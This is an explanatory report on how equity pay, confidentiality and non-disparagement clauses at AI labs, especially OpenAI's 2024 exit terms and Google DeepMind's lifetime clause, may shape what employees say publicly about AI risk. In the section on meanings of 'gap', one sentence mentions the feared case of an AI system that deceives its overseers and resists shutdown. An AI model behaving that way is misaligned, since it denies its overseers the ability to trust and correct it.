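# Equity, non-disparagement agreements and what AI lab employees say publicly about risk

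## Equity, confidentiality and non-disparagement: the terms and the question

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their researchers work with a model before its public release, and many of them know which safety tests the company ran and what the results were. That gives outsiders reason to listen to them when judging how dangerous AI may become. Some speak freely, but thousands of people at these companies have said nothing in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), is one who has spoken. In September 2026 he publicly put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

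What AI lab staff say publicly depends partly on money and contracts. Much of a researcher's pay is equity in their employer. Employment and exit agreements limit what staff may disclose and sometimes what they may criticise. In 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements combined the two by putting departing employees' shares at risk if they criticised the company.

### How labs pay researchers

A lab researcher earns a salary, usually a high one, plus bonuses and equity. In August 2025 OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff one-time bonuses of up to several million dollars each, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Equity is an ownership stake or a claim on the company's value, and labs offer it well beyond their research teams. In May 2024, for example, Anthropic advertised an administrative support job at between $140,000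 and $190,000 a year and described equity as a major part of total pay, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

Equity mostly comes as options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. If that price is $10 and the share is worth $50 when the employee uses the option, the gain is $40 before tax. A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a company's promise to deliver a share once the employee has met its conditions. Options reward people who joined early. For example, Anthropic's options granted in 2023 or earlier have an average price of 52 cents, and the company sold its shares to the public in November 2026 at $83.

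Vesting is the schedule by which employees come to own an equity grant, and the cliff is the first date on which any of it becomes theirs. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation* gives an example of an arrangement common in technology companies, in which 20,000 shares vest over four years with a one-year cliff. Someone who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. An employee who stays owns 5,000 shares after one year, 10,000 after two and all 20,000 after four. Employees who leave partway through generally keep the shares that have vested and forfeit the rest.

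Equity terms differ between labs. OpenAI dropped a six-month wait before its equity begins to vest, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*, an aggregator's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units required both four years' service and the company's stock market listing before they turned into shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, which draws on the company's filing.

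Shares in a private company are also hard to turn into cash, because there is no public market for them. Labs address this with tender offers, which are arranged sales of staff shares. In April 2026 Anthropic completed one for about 180 million shares at roughly $25.91 each, some $4.66 billion in all, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Anyone who sold then received less than a third of the price at which the company listed seven months later. OpenAI ran a tender of about $7 billion for current and former staff in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. The company decides when such a sale happens and who may join it. That may give it a hold over people who left long ago and still own shares. Any such hold will last longest at OpenAI, which does not plan to list until 2027 at the earliest,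 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

Anthropic's listing lets employees reduce their stake only gradually. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and may sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. After that, most must sell through a trading plan, which commits them in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date well before the sale. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that many will have to wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. The company's rule is meant to prevent insider trading, so that managers can talk openly with staff about sensitive matters. It also means that a researcher who learns something alarming at work cannot quickly sell, and stays invested in the company whose conduct is in question.

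### How much money is at stake

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by Fortune (2026). That average is about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before they went public, and total stock-based pay came to 46% of OpenAI's revenue for the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*.

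The usual figure for Anthropic is much larger. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts employees' combined equity at about $232 billion at the listing price, an average of roughly $44 million each. That is the value of everything staff have accumulated, after a steep rise in the share price, whereas OpenAI's $1.5 million is one year's award, so comparing them doesn't show which company pays better.

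The Anthropic total is easy to reproduce. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filing that employees held around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, the options are worth about $80 each, or $144 billion together, and the other awards add about $91 billion. The total includes equity that has not vested. Paper gains on the options alone were $119 billion at the end of September 2026, of which $73 billion had vested, so nearly two-fifths of the gain still depended on staying at the company.

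Holdings also vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million and that about 5,100 of the 5,300 hold more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million. Sacra counted only vested equity and used a lower company valuation, which probably explains much of the difference. Both firms used models because Anthropic did not disclose individual holdings.

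Sums like these could affect what employees say publicly. A holder of $44 million would lose $4.4 million if the share price fell by a tenth, but one researcher's post will seldom move the price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The risk to an employee's own award is more direct, since anyone who resigns or loses the job forfeits whatever has not vested. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they could give up by going, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. His remark is weak evidence about their motives, because he is an outsider who trades in such shares and people also stay in jobs they like.

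### Three promises that people confuse

Employees make several promises to a lab, which press accounts often lump together as "NDAs". Suppose a researcher at an invented lab, Larkfield, wants to publish this sentence: "Larkfield released its new model although its own testers found that it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and that was reckless."

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement, is a promise not to disclose specified information. If Larkfield has kept the testers' finding private, the agreement forbids the researcher to disclose it, which rules out the middle of the sentence. The researcher could not disclose a flattering finding either. The agreement does not stop the researcher from saying "that was reckless", but that judgment will mean little to a reader without the fact behind it.

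A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even using facts that are already public. If Larkfield had published the testers' finding itself, confidentiality would no longer be an obstacle, but the clause would still forbid the researcher to call the release reckless. Depending on the wording, it might even forbid repeating the finding in a way that makes Larkfield look bad. True criticism may still breach the clause. Some of these clauses are mutual, so the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

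A release of claims is a document in which a departing employee gives up the right to sue, often in return for money. After signing one, the researcher could still publish the whole sentence but might be unable to sue Larkfield, for instance over a dismissal that followed an internal complaint about the model. The public can lose information as a result, because lawsuits bring out documents and testimony that would otherwise stay inside the company.

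The three promises are easy to confuse because a departing employee may meet them all in one set of exit papers, with one signature and one payment. Non-disclosure terms are standard at many technology companies, but in 2024 some OpenAI employees objected to the link between non-disparagement and their shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The link matters because of a fourth term, clawback, which lets the company cancel or take back equity that has already vested. A company that believes a former employee has broken a promise normally has to go to court and prove it. With a right of clawback, it can take back the equity first and leave the former employee to sue.

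### Four kinds of speech

These promises restrict some kinds of speech much more than others. A general view on AI risk, such as "there is a one in ten chance that this technology kills everyone", discloses no secret and names no company, so neither confidentiality nor non-disparagement ordinarily covers it, though a manager may still dislike it. Non-disparagement clauses are meant to prevent criticism of one's own employer, such as "Larkfield has no plan for controlling what it is building". Confidentiality promises restrict the disclosure of internal facts, such as the unpublished test result. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees whom it accused of sharing internal information, according to Spiegel Online's *OpenAI feuert nach KI-Enthüllungen mehrere Mitarbeiter* (2026).

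A report to a regulator may contain the same facts as a public statement, but it goes to an authority instead of the public. Some of these reports are protected disclosures, meaning the law shields people from retaliation for reporting wrongdoing or danger. The public doesn't see most of these reports, and a researcher who has never posted about safety may have written to a government agency at length.

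A single statement can combine a general view, criticism of an employer and information about its work. Hubinger gave a general view when he put the chance of extinction above 10%. When he added that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control, he was criticising his employer, and perhaps also telling outsiders something about the state of its research. He wrote this while working at Anthropic, in support of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company with a post accusing frontier labs of "gambling with our lives".

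What an employee's silence suggests therefore depends on the topic. Someone who never mentions internal test results may only be keeping the kind of confidentiality promise that engineers make at any software company, so their silence is almost no evidence of how worried they are. Contract terms are a poor explanation when someone never offers a general view on AI risk. Fear for their career or a lack of interest in the subject might explain it.

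### Three claims, and three meanings of "gap"

People who argue about lab staff and risk mostly defend one of three claims. One is that equity, contracts and fear of dismissal keep researchers from saying how worried they are. If so, people should sound more alarmed once they have left and their money is safe, and anonymous answers should be more pessimistic than signed ones. But leavers are not a random sample, because those who resign over safety were probably the most worried to begin with.

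The opposite claim is that warnings are exaggerated because they raise a company's value, since investors will pay more for a technology powerful enough to end the world. Many readers took Hubinger's post this way, Axios reported, because it came weeks before a listing that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Others saw it as a public relations blunder. They disagree about whether alarm raises or lowers the share price, and employees with millions of dollars in equity have a motive to exaggerate in the first case and to keep quiet in the second. Before the listing, some investors worried about a regulatory crackdown and growing public hostility to AI, and warnings from inside a lab contribute to both.

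Before a company lists its shares, it describes its business and risks in a document called an S-1. After a close reading of Anthropic's, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. This is some evidence against the theory that AI companies emphasize danger as marketing, because a company that thought alarm sold shares would have good reason to put it in front of investors. But Mowshowitz is one commentator, and a company can benefit from a reputation for dangerous power in the newspapers while its lawyers write soberly.

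The remaining claim is that private and public views largely match. The best evidence for it is the age of the public warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk, who owns a lab, has gone as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Marketing alone does not easily explain similar worries from people with such different stakes. But the figures measure different things, since things can go very badly without extinction. All three men are also famous enough to say what they like, so their candour does not show what a researcher two years into a vesting schedule thinks.

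All three claims could be true of different people, or of one person on different subjects, because "gap" has more than one meaning. It may mean a difference in the level of worry, as when a researcher puts the risk at 5% in public and 30% among friends. Such a gap is hard to measure even when people answer honestly, because people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders interpret it as they would the odds of a plane crash.

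It may also mean a difference in which dangers a person ranks as most serious. Two people who both say 10% may have different catastrophes in mind, one a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen and the other an AI system that deceives its overseers and resists shutdown. A researcher could give the same number in public and in private, but talk publicly about terrorists, for whom no one blames the lab, while privately worrying more about the lab's own system.

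Or the gap may be in what staff say about their employer. A researcher may state their level of worry accurately and rank the dangers honestly, publicly and under their own name, and leave out only that their own company cut short a test. Non-disparagement and confidentiality terms bear most directly on this last kind of gap, and a survey that asks staff for their probability of doom would miss it.

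## How OpenAI tied vested equity to silence, and how it withdrew in May 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI's documents made a departing employee's vested equity depend on signing a release of claims. Those who signed also promised never to criticise the company and to keep the release's terms secret, so they could not explain their silence. OpenAI dropped the arrangement within a week of the first press report. The company says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat may still have kept people quiet.

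### How the documents fitted together

OpenAI then paid its staff in profit participation units, which gave the holder a share in the company's future profits up to a cap. Unlike stock options, units did not have to be exercised to have value, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide by the wealth adviser Aspiriant. Profits were far off, and OpenAI warned members of its holding company that there might never be any. In practice, staff made money from units by selling them to investors.

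Employees held units in Aestas Management Company, LLC that corresponded to units in a second company, Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which chief executive Sam Altman signed that April, contains the rules for the second company. Grants vested over four years with a one-year cliff.

Employees who left OpenAI had 60 days to give the company a general release of claims. If they missed the deadline, the company would cancel all their units, including vested ones, with effect from the day they left. They would also have to return any profits the company had paid them on the units since leaving.

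OpenAI could largely choose the wording of the release, which had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". There were a few limits, such as that OpenAI could not make leavers give up claims over things it did after they had gone. The clause concerned only legal claims and did not mention criticism, so an employee who read it on joining would probably have expected to give up the right to sue and nothing more.

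The agreement also let OpenAI cancel the vested units of a member it removed either for cause or because it had decided in good faith that their continued membership would seriously harm its interests. Vox described this power as covering any employee OpenAI dismissed. The text is narrower, though a company could interpret "harm to its interests" very broadly.

OpenAI could also buy out a former employee's units at any time for their fair market value, which would end the holder's share in later growth. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion in a staff share sale in February 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024), and at $852 billion in the sale of August 2026. Someone bought out at the earlier price would have missed most of that rise, although each unit's value grew proportionally less than the company's because OpenAI sold new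 equity in between.

Employees who resigned learned of the 60-day rule from a standard letter. In the 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) told them that anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", and cited their grant agreements as the source of the rule. Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, the general counsel, signed the letter.

The release was a contract headed "General Release", and it contained the three promises that people tend to confuse. The employee gave up the right to sue over almost anything that had happened up to that date, including wrongful dismissal and retaliation for whistleblowing. They repeated the promise they had made on joining to keep OpenAI's internal information confidential. They also promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to anyone about OpenAI, its directors, staff or investors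 "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".

The non-disparagement clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, therefore described it in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) as a lifelong ban on criticism. The release did allow some disclosures, such as those made to government agencies or under court order. Whether a court would have upheld the rest is a separate question.

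In return for their silence, departing employees kept only the units that had already vested. Employers often pay for such promises with severance, which an employee can refuse without losing anything they already have. An employee who refused OpenAI's terms risked losing pay they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

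Another clause required employees to keep the terms of the release secret forever. They could tell only a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and they were liable if any of those people told anyone else. The clause did not explicitly forbid mentioning that the agreement existed, but an employee who said "I have promised not to criticise OpenAI" would have disclosed one of its terms.

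Former employees who signed could still lose their units if they later spoke out. If OpenAI established that someone had broken one of these promises, it could recover the equity and claim damages. Disputes went to a private arbitrator, and the losing side paid the winner's legal fees.

Departing employees also had little time to review the terms. The release lapsed unless they signed within seven days, although the holding company's agreement allowed 60. When one asked for another week, OpenAI replied that it needed the signature within seven days, according to emails that Vox obtained. Another asked for two more weeks and was reminded that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Vox found that most people gave in and signed.

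### Control over who could sell

OpenAI could also make units nearly worthless to their owner without cancelling any. Under the Aestas agreement, holders could not transfer units without the company's consent, and leaving gave them no right to a payout. Without that consent, they could sell only in tender offers, and the company's manager decided when to hold one, the price, how many units people could sell and who could take part.

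Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee, now leads research at METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. She has said that OpenAI would not let her donate her units or give them to another employee, and that she had only occasional chances to sell them. In 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of the proceeds from their eventual sale. She was able to sell them all in 2023.

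OpenAI used this control to threaten at least one former employee. After he refused to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, the company stopped saying that it might cancel his units and instead told him that people who did not sign would be ineligible for future tender offers, according to documents that Vox reviewed.

If OpenAI barred someone with $2 million of vested units from every sale, it could truthfully say that it had never taken the units. But the owner could not turn them into cash until the company went public or let them sell. They also could not borrow freely against the units, because pledging them required OpenAI's consent too.

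OpenAI told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price as everyone else, wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. That may have been true of the price, but an equal price is little benefit to a former employee who may sell only a few units. According to Fortune (2024), the rules of earlier tender offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors.

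### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI by mid-April 2024, did not sign the agreement, although he was giving up a large sum. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He wanted to stay free to criticise it, though he wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

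Kokotajlo found the units hard to value and gave no dollar figure, but he estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When asked on an internet forum, he confirmed that this net worth included the units, so by his estimate they were worth more than five times everything else the family owned.

When Piper first reported the case, Kokotajlo believed he had forfeited the units. Six days later OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. If that is right, he never lost the stake, but he could not have known this when he refused to sign. He was also still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so refusing did not free him to say everything he knew.

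### How an unused threat can silence people

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never carried out the threat. That could mean the threat was empty, but it is also what one would expect if the threat worked, because a company has no reason to cancel units while everyone signs and stays quiet.

If a former employee with $2 million of vested units believed there was a 10% chance that OpenAI would enforce its terms and take the units over a published criticism, the expected loss from publishing would be $200,000. Publishing would have to be worth at least that much to the employee, but most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people.

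The risk is worse for someone whose wealth is nearly all in that stake. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth, so losing a given share of one's wealth is equally painful for rich and poor. On that assumption, the most a person would pay to be rid of the risk is W × (1 − (1 − s)^p), where W is their total wealth, s is the share at stake and p is the chance of losing it.

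Someone worth $20 million would pay about $210,000 to remove a 10% risk of losing $2 million, close to the expected loss of $200,000. If the $2 million were 85% of everything they owned, as in Kokotajlo's case, they would pay about $407,000, or about $44,000 if the chance of enforcement were only 1%. These figures leave out the cost of arbitration against the company, which would be substantial even for someone who expected to win.

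The 10% is invented, though, and some people who signed thought the chance was close to zero. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a forum post, asked former staff to say whether they were still bound. Barnes commented there that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she thought that suing over such criticism would hurt OpenAI itself. Signing probably did affect her somewhat, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that labs would trust her with confidential information.

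Barnes thought confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power over people's careers did more to hold back safety criticism than non-disparagement clauses did. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, thought the contract's main effect depended on how constrained each person felt by it. He pointed out that some may not have noticed the clause, in which case it could not have deterred them.

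This testimony comes from people willing to discuss the agreement in public, who are probably less fearful than those who said nothing. The clause most likely had the strongest effect on people who had read it closely and still held most of their wealth in OpenAI units, but nobody has measured how many there were.

### From the first report to the memo

Vox published Piper's first report on Friday 17 May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-led its long-term safety team with him, had resigned earlier that week, and outsiders were wondering why former staff said so little about the company. After publication, OpenAI told Piper in a statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied,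 "This statement reflects reality."

On 18 May, Altman apologised on X for a provision about "potential equity cancellation" in the company's exit papers. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it and was changing the language.

Vox published the leaked documents on Wednesday 22 May. Bloomberg reported that Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, took questions about the agreements at a regular staff meeting that day. By that evening OpenAI had told Vox in a fuller statement that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the clauses they had signed "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

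On Thursday 23 May, OpenAI sent former staff a memo, which CNBC saw and reported on. The company acknowledged that they might have been told to sign a general release to keep their vested units. It promised not to cancel those units, whether or not the person had signed, and not to enforce the non-disparagement clause. It also said it would not enforce clauses barring them from recruiting its staff or approaching its business partners.

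The exception for mutual agreements covered people who had negotiated a promise that OpenAI would not criticise them either. OpenAI did not publish a list of them. In a comment on the forum post, Piper wrote that the group included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had worked at OpenAI before founding the rival lab. Hilton guessed that it was only the original Anthropic founders and a handful of other senior people. If they are right, the exception was small but covered some of the people best placed to judge how OpenAI's leaders behaved.

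### What Altman and Kwon said they knew

In his apology, Altman wrote of the exit terms that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Four days later, Vox showed that he had signed the holding company's agreement, which allowed OpenAI to cancel members' units. His signature appears three times, both as chief executive of the company that manages Aestas and under a power of attorney for the members.

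Altman's signatures on the documents are weaker evidence that he knew than Gizmodo suggested. The cancellation clause is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely. Altman may also have known about the clause but not that staff were using it to pressure departing employees.

But OpenAI was aware of the clause, and cited the holding company's agreement as the source of its authority when a former employee challenged it. Vox asked OpenAI how such clauses could have entered the agreement without Altman's knowledge but did not get a direct answer.

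Kwon's account is harder to square with the documents. He told employees in an internal message that the provision had been there since 2019, that "the team did catch this ~month ago" and that the delay was his fault. Yet he had signed the 2024 exit letter, which states the threat in one plain sentence on its first page. A general counsel may sign a template many times without rereading it, but his department was responsible for knowing what it required.

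A month before the leak was around 22 April, shortly after Kokotajlo left without signing. His refusal, for which he was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, may have drawn the lawyers' attention to the provision, though Kwon did not say so.

Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was the named signatory on the General Release, and Vox reported that he signed it. The general counsel and the head of personnel were also involved in the exit papers, so it is difficult to blame the terms on a junior lawyer, whatever Altman knew.

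### How many people OpenAI released

OpenAI never published a count of the former employees it released from non-disparagement agreements. It confirmed only that it was releasing "a majority" of past employees, Bloomberg reported. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* gives the only other numbers. It concludes from an incomplete list of former staff that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported a release by about the start of June 2024.

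The compilers also listed people who had never been under the agreement, including Kokotajlo and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. Hubinger had either declined to sign it or never been offered it.

Five out of 500 is probably a poor measure of how many people OpenAI released. One former employee explained in a comment that he had wanted to announce his release but realised he was still bound not to mention the agreement. He wrote to OpenAI's personnel department for permission and received it. Others may not have thought to ask, or may not have wanted to join a public controversy.

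Piper's reporting is better evidence. She wrote that about half a dozen people she had spoken to before the memo all later told her OpenAI had released them, and that many others had since confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and been left out, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not always receive an email, but they could get a release by asking for one. Her sources were people willing to talk to a journalist, so she could have missed some who were left out. But OpenAI would have been foolish to announce a general release and quietly withhold it from hundreds of people who might talk to each other.

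Some of the release emails stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while others released the person outright from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions. A company can change its intentions, and the General Release required any amendment to be in writing and signed by both sides. Barnes noted that this left the legal status of her own email unclear.

### What changed afterwards

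The memo did not mention tender offers, and former staff still feared that OpenAI would exclude them from these sales. In late May one of them asked the company whether it would do so "under any circumstances", according to CNBC (2024). OpenAI told CNBC in June that all eligible current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed at departure. This did not settle whether former staff could be excluded, because the company decided who was eligible.

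Later that month OpenAI changed the policy. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees would take part in the annual tender offers on equal terms, with "the same sales limit" for all sellers. This change probably mattered more to former staff than the promise not to cancel units, since OpenAI said it had never cancelled any. By August, whistleblowers had also complained to the US securities regulator about OpenAI's agreements, according to a letter from US Senator Grassley to Altman (Grassley, 2024).

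OpenAI seems to have kept to the new policy in its next sales. Former staff could join the late 2024 offer on the looser terms, and Fortune noted that even Anthropic's Dario Amodei might be able to sell any OpenAI shares he owned. Fortune (2025) reported that a planned $6 billion sale in August 2025 also included current and former employees.

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit limited liability company became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the agreement with the state under which it converted. The restructuring also turned profit participation units into standard equity, according to the National Law Review. Newer grants are restricted stock units.

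The Aestas agreement was written for a type of company and a type of unit that OpenAI no longer uses, so its 60-day rule may no longer apply. Public documents do not make clear whether the newer equity agreements contain anything similar, and a change of corporate form does not by itself prevent a company from including such a condition. OpenAI's promises of May and June 2024 are therefore better evidence of its present policy than the restructuring is.

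OpenAI has kept some control over share sales. In May 2026, Aspiriant still listed eligibility rules for tender offers among the distinctive features of OpenAI equity. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left in July 2026 after eight months, told Fortune that he had about $700,000 of shares he could not sell until OpenAI had gone public and a further waiting period had passed (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I’m just stuck’*).

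Ho had nevertheless posted, within a day of announcing his departure, that frontier labs were overvalued and that colleagues should sell if they could. His shares were a huge part of his net worth, and the post might have lowered their value, but he evidently did not expect to lose the shares themselves over it. This is some evidence that the 2024 withdrawal has held, though it is only one case, and Ho was criticising the price of AI companies rather than how OpenAI handles safety.

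## Non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs

OpenAI put its ban on criticism in exit agreements. In autumn 2026, some researchers at Google DeepMind in London found a similar ban in agreements they had signed to get the job. It had no end date, so on paper it would bind them for life. Anthropic has also used non-disparagement clauses, mostly in severance agreements, and in 2024 it promised to stop using them routinely. Neither company is known to have threatened anyone's vested equity, so these cases are probably a better guide than OpenAI's to ordinary corporate practice.

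### How the DeepMind clause became public

The two people who exposed the clause had resigned over military work. In April 2026, Google announced a deal that lets the Pentagon run Google's AI models on classified systems. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", with some limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google and Amazon also share a $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to supply cloud services to the Israeli government.

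Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, thought Google had too little control over how the Pentagon would use its models, and he quit in early October. In September 2026 he had made a formal protected disclosure objecting to a clause in the confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024, but by his account nothing changed. On 21 October he posted the clause on X, writing that it "forbids any criticism forever" and had no exemption for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

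British law already overrides such a clause where it would stop a protected disclosure. But an employee who read the agreement without knowing the law might think they could not even write to a regulator. Calling the document a confidentiality agreement was also misleading because, by Kirsch's account, it covered opinions and publicly available facts too.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, spent three years at DeepMind applying machine learning to electricity grids. Her last day was 20 October, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026), which quotes the farewell letter on her website. The next day she told the BBC, "In principle I'm not allowed to criticise Google for the duration of my life," but said that its push into military operations made her ashamed to work there.

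One DeepMind engineer's complaint differs from the warnings about extinction. HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that she sees the danger in people choosing to deploy AI without limits, and thinks attention to "rogue" models lets company leaders avoid responsibility.

Despite the clause, Liguori helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February 2026, while she still worked there. The banners included "No AI in the kill chain". Google is not known to have taken legal action against her or Kirsch. These two public breaches don't show how many other employees obeyed the clause.

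Liguori and Kirsch also explained their colleagues' silence differently. Liguori said people were afraid of retaliation and of damaging their careers, a fear that could persist even if Google deleted the clause. Kirsch wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because their contracts prohibited public criticism, according to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026). Both explanations could be true, for different colleagues.

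### The staff protest

After Liguori's interview, current staff in Britain checked their own contracts, and some found the same clause. The Washington Post read one of these contracts, and Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) notes that the ban in it had no expiry date. The Post also interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared the company's reaction. Dozens of staff had discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, where some criticised it openly and others posted an emoji reading "1984".

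According to NDTV, one of the two employees said that the public often learns about AI's harms only from the people who work on it. One of them doubted that Google could enforce the clause and concluded that its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many staff had signed the clause as a condition of employment. If they looked at it only because of a BBC interview, many had probably forgotten it or never noticed it, so it can't have deterred those people before October 2026.

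The evidence that the clause exists is strong. A newspaper read a contract, Kirsch posted the wording, and Google has described removing part of the clause from its newer terms. It is much harder to tell how many people signed it, or what they would otherwise have said. The dozens of people who criticised their employer in a chat it runs are a small part of DeepMind's staff, although doing so takes some courage.

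### What Google changed, and for whom

On Friday 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires, "removing the post-termination aspect of non-disparagement clauses".

That wording implies new hires still promise not to criticise Google while they work there. A researcher who joins now and comes to believe a planned release is reckless would have to resign before saying so publicly. This restriction may matter more than the lifetime ban to outsiders who want to hear a warning before the release, though the press has covered it much less.

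Staff with older contracts have only the executive's assurance, and they want Google to amend those contracts. An internal message is poor protection because the executive may leave, the company may change its mind, and a former employee deciding whether to publish in ten years' time will no longer be able to look it up. OpenAI at least wrote to its former staff in 2024, although some of the emails were vague about their legal effect. Google's approach also leaves the strictest wording in the contracts of people who joined earlier, who tend to know more about how the lab makes decisions.

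Google may have left the clause in old contracts because amending them is tedious legal work, though a short letter waiving it would be enough. If Google will never enforce the clause, keeping it benefits the company only by making people who doubt that assurance more cautious. Inertia seems at least as likely an explanation as intimidation, but a nervous employee would stay quiet in either case.

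The company says it encourages open discussion of safety, lets staff raise concerns through internal channels, and has strict policies against retaliation. Kirsch used a formal channel in September and saw no result. The executive's assurance came nine days after Kirsch and Liguori went public, which suggests that publicity achieved more than the internal route, at least for staff who leave. Google did not say when it changed the terms for new hires, so that change may have come before the publicity.

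TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that DeepMind's non-compete clauses kept some staff out of the industry for up to a year, and that Google defended them as standard. These clauses don't restrict what people say, but someone who hopes Google will waive the wait has a reason not to criticize the company when they leave.

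### Signing on joining and signing on leaving

Job applicants get no separate payment for promising not to criticise the company. The promise is part of the job offer, and refusing it probably means losing the offer. Applicants also can't judge what they are giving up, because they have not yet seen anything inside the company they might want to criticise. After they leave, the ban covers everyone who signed, including people who resign on good terms and take no money when they go.

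An employee offered the same clause in a severance agreement can make a better-informed choice. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, lays off a researcher earning $300,000 a year and offers three months' pay ($75,000) in return for silence. By then the researcher knows whether they have anything worth saying. They can ask for an exception for safety concerns, or turn down the money and speak.

Contract law encourages companies to offer severance pay in exchange for non-disparagement agreements. A commenter in the forum thread *call for attorneys for openai employees and ex employees* argued that a company generally can't add new terms without promising something in return. Severance pay meets that requirement, unlike the vested units that OpenAI's departing employees already owned.

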